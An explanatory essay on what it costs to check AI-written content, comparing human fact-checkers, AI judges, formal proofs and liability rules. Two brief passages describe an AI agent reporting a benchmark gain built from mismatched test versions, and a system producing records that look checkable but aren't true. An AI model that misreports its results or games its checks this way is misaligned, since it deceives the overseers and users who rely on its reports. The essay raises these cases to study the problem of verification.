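Human checking remains expensive even when software has already done the searching. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators each judged about 1,900 claims that AI models had made in Japanese, using up to ten preselected web pages per claim. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or $2.50 for each annotator's judgment, which is equivalent to five minutes' pay at $30 an hour. At that price, having one person check a 200-claim report would cost $500.

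In 2024, SAFE, the system that looked up facts with Google Search, was more than 20 times cheaper than human annotators, according to its developers. Prices in 2026 suggest a larger gap for simple checks. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check whether references are real, puts the cost of one model call per reference at a few cents. An agent that uses tools costs two to five times as much but isn't proportionally more accurate. Programs that follow fixed rules cost a fraction of a cent, and one performed about as well as a good language model. The most expensive model was only average at avoiding false alarms.

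Comparing a claim with a table of data takes even less time. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a program that used no language model typically checked the 14 claims in an explanation in about nine millionths of a second.

Checking a whole article takes more work, because the software has to find its own evidence. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write deliberately misleading articles and used an AI agent to check them on the web. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.9 cents, almost two-thirds of which went on web searches. For the cheapest of the seven models, checking an article cost 169 times as much as writing it.

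| Check | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing claims with a table of data | Practically nothing | *VERITYGATE* |
| Checking one reference by fixed rules | A fraction of a cent | *HALLMARK* |
| Checking one reference with a language model | Cents | *HALLMARK* |
| Checking one article with an agent that searches the web | 18 cents | Huang and colleagues |
| One person judging one claim from selected pages | $2.50 | Niwa and colleagues |
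| A magazine checker on a feature of 3,100 words | $700 to $860 (2018) | Borel and colleagues |

The ratio of 169 to 1 matters to a platform that receives thousands of articles from strangers and pays for every check. A publisher that checks its own articles can easily afford 18 cents. But the checks in the table are not interchangeable. The agent in *VEX-Bench* couldn't settle claims that required an expert or private records, and the magazine checker's price includes phone calls and arguments about wording.

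Automation has made look-up checks quick because the answer is already written down, such as a date in a notice or a figure in a table. A phone call still takes as long as the conversation, and someone still has to decide whether "dropped its case" is a fair description of what happened. In an invented example, a checker spends 25 hours on a feature, 15 of them on look-ups and 10 on calls and judgment. Software that did all the look-ups would save 60 per cent of the checker's time, and faster software would save no more because the calls and judgment would still take 10 hours.

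A quick check may also depend on work done earlier. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) imagine an AI agent reporting that its method scored 58.1 on a test, compared with 52.3 for an older method. Both figures are real, but they come from different versions of the test. Rerunning the new method takes about 40 minutes of computing and gives 58.1 again, so a reviewer who does this misses the problem. If the agent saved the settings of both runs, software can find the mismatch in about three seconds. The total effort therefore includes making the report checkable, running the check, and finding out how far to trust the result.

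### Fifty-two articles in a day

AI-assisted reporters can write much faster than people can check their work, as the business news site Quartz shows. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026. He estimates that the reporter produces about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources, on subjects ranging from dog breeds to drug research.

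Discover sets a pace of 60 to 80 words an hour for checking short items. At that pace, one day's articles would take 250 to 333 hours to check. Quartz would need 31 to 42 people working eight-hour days, more than the 30 in The New Yorker's checking department, at a cost of $7,500 to $10,000 a day. An AI agent at *VEX-Bench*'s average price would cost less than $10. Without other help, the reporter working an eight-hour day has about nine minutes per article for everything, including reading the source.

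Even when output is high, rewrites that stay close to a reliable source may contain few errors, and software can easily compare the two texts. That comparison would catch a changed figure but not an error in the source. Reporting such an error is harder when the site provides no email address for the reporter, as Waugh found.

Quartz's business model helps explain the choice. Waugh says news on the open web is increasingly hard to make money from because Google and social media send fewer readers. The company seems to put its original journalism into newsletters and a podcast, and to fill the website cheaply. If an article earns only a few dollars, paying $100 to check it would wipe out the profit, even if the errors caught would have done readers more than $100 worth of harm.

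### Why cheap writing can leave more work unchecked

Economists have begun to model what happens when writing becomes cheap but checking doesn't. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, sort tasks by whether AI can do them more cheaply than a person and whether people can afford to verify the result:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
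| AI does it more cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI doesn't | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Finding the date of a regulator's decision belongs in the safe zone. A forecast of ferry prices ten years from now belongs in the runaway risk zone, because an AI can write one in seconds but nobody will know for years whether it was right. The paper expresses the cost of verification as:

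**Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience**

An experienced person can often judge a result without waiting for the outcome, which lowers the cost of verification. But if experts' wages rise faster than their experience shortens the work, verification becomes more expensive. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of experts, because AI now does the routine work that beginners used to learn from, and experts' corrections become training data for the systems that will replace them.

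Part of the paper's conclusion, that human verification stays scarce, follows from its definitions. Once software can perform a check, the model classes that check as ordinary execution, so human verification includes only what machines can't yet do. The formula also counts time spent waiting the same as time spent working. Both choices suit an investor who will answer for a decision years later better than a checker who spends two minutes opening a notice. The model is still useful for identifying claims that are easy to write but hard to check, such as forecasts and statements about causes.

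Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a single worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker and the employer both gain from success, but they value success and effort differently. Applying the paper's default numbers to a worker for whom the manual task costs 2 units of effort gives these results:

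| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Uses AI and checks nothing | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI and checks, with a good eye for errors | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is good at finding errors checks the AI's output, which benefits both the worker and the employer. For a worker who is bad at it, checking isn't worth the effort. That worker gains 0.6 by using the AI without checking its output, while the employer loses 2.0. The worker knows the AI is less reliable and is still better off using it, so this result doesn't require laziness or excessive trust.

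Behaviour in the model can also change suddenly. If checking isn't worthwhile, the worker does everything by hand when the manual task takes less than 1.4 units of effort and hands everything to the AI when it takes more. An employer who sees careful work this month therefore can't assume that a slightly better or more convenient tool will change it only slightly. Real people don't know these probabilities exactly, and many would switch gradually. But an employer can still act on the basic result by giving workers a reason to care about errors and making errors easier to find.

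### Raising the price of writing

Writing a plausible paper used to take months of work and considerable expertise, which gave science a rough filter that nobody had designed. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to verify. In Ma's view, better AI won't solve the problem by itself. Companies that sell fake papers can keep using cheap, unreliable models as long as plausible text gets through. A better writing model also lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checking model still has to go through each one.

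arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, has responded by restricting what people can submit. In October 2025 its computer science section began accepting survey articles only if they had already passed peer review. Ma reports that it did so because AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write.

An archive could also limit how many papers each person may submit. Suppose it receives 40,000 papers a month and sets a limit of two per person. The total might not fall, because 20,000 people could submit that many without exceeding the limit. The rule would stop one person from flooding the archive, but it would also delay productive researchers whose work is sound, and it wouldn't help moderators tell good papers from bad ones. Checking all 40,000 papers for just five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a month.

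Ma proposes making papers easier to check. Authors would publish a "blueprint" with each paper, listing its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and showing which evidence supports which claim. A reviewer could then examine one link at a time without reconstructing the argument from the text. If a blueprint takes an author five hours and saves each careful reader half an hour, it saves time overall once more than ten people use it.

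Few private AI reports have ten careful readers. But a research agent already handles the passages behind its claims, so it can record which passage supports each claim as it works, without five hours of extra labour. Qian and Ge warn that a system can learn to produce records that look easy to check but aren't true. A checker therefore still has to open some of the sources, even when the records look complete.

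### Could cheap AI checkers close the gap?

One reply to these theories is that checking is becoming cheap too. If an agent can check an article for 18 cents, a publisher can check every article, or check each one five times. Even a mediocre checker helps if it catches errors that nobody would otherwise look for, and prices will probably keep falling. This reply is largely right for dead links, copied figures and quotations.

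The checkers are less reliable when they have to interpret what they read. Niwa and colleagues gave models the relevant source page and asked whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-5.1 was right about 74 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 75 per cent. Sonnet 5 did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question (67 per cent) than on supplementary ones (77 per cent). Errors in the direct answer usually do the most harm, so average accuracy can overstate how much harm a checker prevents.

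The text surrounding a claim can also mislead a checker. When Niwa and colleagues showed the models the full AI answer that a claim came from, the share of claims that one small open model labelled as supported rose from 54 to 93 per cent. The model had been instructed to use the rest of the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

Running a second AI checker helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. In the 200-claim report with ten errors, the first checker misses two. A second, equally good checker would catch an average of 1.6 of those if its mistakes were independent, but only about 1.2 with the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families. If the checkers' false alarms overlap to the same degree, the second would also add about seven new ones, so only roughly one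 in seven of its new flags would point to a real error.

Companies also have to pay people to find out how good the checker is. Suppose that a company wants to know how often a model's answers are correct and asks an AI judge. The judge rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones, so the company has to adjust the result:

**True accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)**

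As a judge on a test with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 per cent of right answers and 40.2 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, if it accepts 66 per cent of a model's answers, about 58 per cent of all the model's answers are correct. But a company can measure the judge's two rates only by having people label examples, and it might need fewer labels to learn the model's accuracy if people checked a random sample of the model's answers instead.

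Choi and colleagues compared the two methods for 56 pairs of models, with one model in each pair answering and the other judging. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on a text-based test, and in none on a test with images. A judge's accuracy alone did not reliably predict whether it would save labels. Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels. GPT-5.5 answers about 80 per cent of those questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right nearly as often.

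When Choi and colleagues included the price of running the judge, each of the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount: $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. At $2.50 per label, four of them would save money. These figures are for estimating how often a model is right, not for finding individual errors, and the judges assessed answers to multiple-choice questions, not citations. The figures still show why an inexpensive judge doesn't eliminate the cost of human checking.

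Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, describe another problem for AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever their checker accepts. As new truths become harder to find, errors can make up a larger share of what the system keeps. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate results, of which 100 are new and true, 500 are false, and the rest repeat earlier finds. Its checker accepts 90 per cent of the true results and 2 per cent of the false ones, so the system keeps 90 new truths and 10 errors. After it has found the easy results, only 5 in 1,000 candidates are new and true. If 500 are still false, it keeps 4.5 new truths and 10 errors, even though the checker is as good as before. A research agent that learns from its accepted findings could then build on those errors.

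### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics largely avoids these problems when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean and a computer checks every step. A proof that skips a step or uses a false rule fails, however convincing it looks. In the cost model, the detection rate is close to 100 per cent and the false alarm rate is close to zero. Repeated attempts are also harmless, because 1,000 failed proofs don't make the next one more likely to pass by mistake.

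Avestimehr and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by generating formal proofs and checking them. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of checking "easy verification" because people can rely on the result without understanding how the machine found it. They contrast it with thalidomide, a drug that chemists made before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

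Formal proof also makes it easier to divide the work. Ma describes a tool called leanblueprint, which breaks a long theorem into a network of smaller statements. A contributor can prove one statement without understanding the whole, and the computer checks each proof, so the organizers don't have to trust the contributors.

The computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the person or AI that translated the problem into Lean made a mistake, the computer will certify the wrong theorem. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

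This method works for only a few of the claims in a research report. Software can calculate the time between June 2024 and March 2025 exactly, if those dates are correct. No formal rule determines whether a notice is authentic, whether "dropped" is a fair word for "closed", or whether an investigation caused prices to fall.

### Who pays for a missed error

The party that could prevent an error most cheaply often isn't the one that suffers from it:

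| Error | Who loses | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A private AI report gives the wrong closing date | The user, who plans around it | The AI company, with an automated look-up |
| The report says that the ferry company's director resigned over fraud | The director | The user, with a phone call before sharing it |
| A published article says that the investigation brought prices down | Readers who rely on it | The writer or an editor |

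At the 1 per cent error rate, removing an error from the 200-claim report costs about $23. If an AI company bears the whole loss, checking saves it money when the average error would cost more than $23. If it bears only a tenth of the loss and users bear the rest, the average error must cost more than $230 before checking saves the company money. When the average error costs between $23 and $230, errors will reach users even though removing them would cost less than the total loss they cause.

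Catalini and colleagues find the same problem across a market. Each company pays for all of its own checks, but the tools and experience those checks produce also help its competitors. Buyers who can't tell a checked report from an unchecked one will choose the cheaper one, which makes it hard for careful companies to charge more. Publishers also can't rely on later corrections to reduce the loss from errors, since newspapers correct fewer than 2 per cent of flawed stories.

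Libel law moves some of the loss back to the publisher, because people can sue over published false statements that damage their reputations. It also gives publishers a reason to check carefully, since a thorough check can help their defence in American courts.

Libel law covers damage to reputation, so it applies to few of the errors in a typical report. Someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong date loses time or money instead. A publisher that thinks only about lawsuits would check every claim about a company's director but leave a ferry timetable unchecked.

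AI also makes responsibility less clear. If a research agent invents the director's resignation, the user forwards the report and a newspaper prints the claim, all three have helped spread it. Traditionally, someone who repeats a libel can be liable along with its author, which gives the user and the newspaper a reason to check. The AI company could have prevented the error for every user at once, but it has less reason to do so if its customers bear the consequences. Lawyers have paid fines for citing invented court cases, while opponents and judges have lost time.

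Catalini and colleagues recommend making the companies that use AI bear more of the losses, through strict liability, compulsory insurance or rules requiring records of what the system did. They expect some companies to sell guaranteed results instead of just software, and to compensate customers if those results are wrong. This could favour large companies with enough money to cover claims. It could also discourage useful but uncertain answers if courts treated every error alike.

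To price such a guarantee, an insurer would need to know how many errors survive the checks. Suppose a report starts with two errors, the checks catch 80 per cent of them, and each surviving error costs the customer $500. The insurer should expect to pay $200 per report. If the checks actually catch only half the errors, it should expect to pay $500. Unlike most publishers, the insurer would therefore have a direct financial reason to plant errors and measure how many the checks catch.
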